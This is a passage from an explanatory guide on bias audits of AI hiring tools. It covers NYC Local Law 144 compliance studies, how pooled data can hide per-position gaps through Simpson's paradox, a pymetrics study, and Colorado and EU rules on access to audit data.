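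### What employers published

Few employers seem to have published an audit. Researchers who checked 267 employers found 14 audit reports and 12 of the notices that the law requires for candidates, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't check. The researchers called this "null compliance".

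The audits the researchers did find looked good, with 96% of the impact ratios above 0.8. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable audits, since a lawyer might consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier 96%, because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

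About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In another set of test data, every group had the same selection rate. When auditors had pooled real records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

A more common problem was missing demographic data, which affected 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all x applicants of unknown race belonged to one group and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have:

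selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x).

Suppose a tool selects 50 of a group's 100 known applicants, and the highest selection rate of any group is 55%. The published impact ratio is then 0.91. If another 50 applicants didn't state their race, they could all belong to this group, and the tool could have rejected or selected all of them. The group's true selection rate could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 67%, and its impact ratio from 0.61 to 1.21. Where the audits gave enough information for this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumption about the missing applicants is deliberately extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when the researchers instead assumed that they had the same mix of groups as the known ones.

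In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

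### When a pooled audit hides a gap

Even an employer that follows every rule can publish a misleading audit, because the auditor may combine applicants for different jobs. DCWP's guidance says that employers can pool their data without having used the tool for the same type of position. Suppose two groups, A and B, apply for two jobs:

| | Group A passed | Group B passed | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
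| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 200 of 800 (25%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.40 |
| Both jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 1.00 |

The tool favours group A in both jobs, yet the pooled audit shows equal pass rates. Most of group B applied for job 1, where the tool passes more people, and this exactly offsets B's lower pass rate within each job. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

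Pooling can also create a gap between groups when there is none within any job. The tool might pass 50% of both groups in job 1 and 10% of both in job 2. If most of A applied for job 1 and most of B for job 2, in the same 800-to-200 proportions, the pooled pass rates would be 42% for A and 18% for B, and the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.43.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, showed that pooling hides gaps in practice. They obtained about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022 and all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model for each position compares their play with that of the employer's current staff. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score above 0.5, and the rest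 are likely to be rejected before a person looks at their application.

The researchers first pooled all the applications, as an earlier study by pymetrics staff had done, and found no racial group with an impact ratio below 0.8. They then tested each position separately, counting it as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to adjust for the number of positions tested.

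| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have advanced. Pymetrics, the vendor, aims to remove such gaps from every model it builds, but its own checks evidently didn't prevent them.

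In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana illustrates the pattern with a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. These gaps cancel because they are in opposite directions. A pooled audit would miss them, and it would also miss gaps like those in the table of two jobs, which both disadvantage B.

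Testing each position separately leaves much smaller samples. The average position received 2,404 applications, but most applicants didn't report their race, and only 3.6% of applicants said they were Black, which would be about 86 people per position. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they could test fewer than half of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They expect their figures to understate the problem.

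The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and tools that read CVs may behave differently. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't calculate error rates or determine whether the gaps were illegal. Their recommendation that auditors calculate impact ratios for each position doesn't depend on the vendor's method or on job performance data. Federal guidelines already treat jobs separately, and a vendor with the pooled data normally knows which position each application was for.

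The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Impact ratios can't show this harm, and an auditor who examines one employer's tool at a time can't see it, even with every applicant's race on record.

### What access other laws give

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than New York by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side in April 2026. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Colorado repealed the act on May 14, before it took effect.

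Colorado's replacement for its AI Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*), and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. People who receive an unfavourable decision can ask which inputs and data the system used and request a human review (Mondaq, *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*). These rights help someone challenge their own rejection, but one person's file can't reveal a gap between groups. A researcher could collect files from many volunteers, though volunteers may differ from other applicants.

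The European Union's AI Act gives public authorities much deeper access. It classifies systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk. Under Article 74, providers of high-risk systems must give market surveillance authorities access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data that the authorities need for their work. An authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that testing and the other material are not enough. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation. If the documentation is insufficient, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

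An authority with these powers could count the training examples from each group, which most of the auditors described so far could not do. These articles don't give journalists or academics the same rights. The high-risk requirements were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for uses such as hiring to December 2027 at the latest. The date may have changed, so it is worth checking the current text of the Act before planning an audit around them.

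Another EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, applicants must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and be studying risks to society such as discrimination. The detailed rules for these applications took effect on October 29, 2025. Article 40 does not give researchers a model's weights, but records of what a platform's moderation system removed could be enough to compare groups if the researchers can establish group membership and the correct decision in each case.

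These rules don't cover companies that only sell hiring software. Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics agreed to share them and accepted that it could not veto the results. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to do the same. They suggest that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU does for large platforms.
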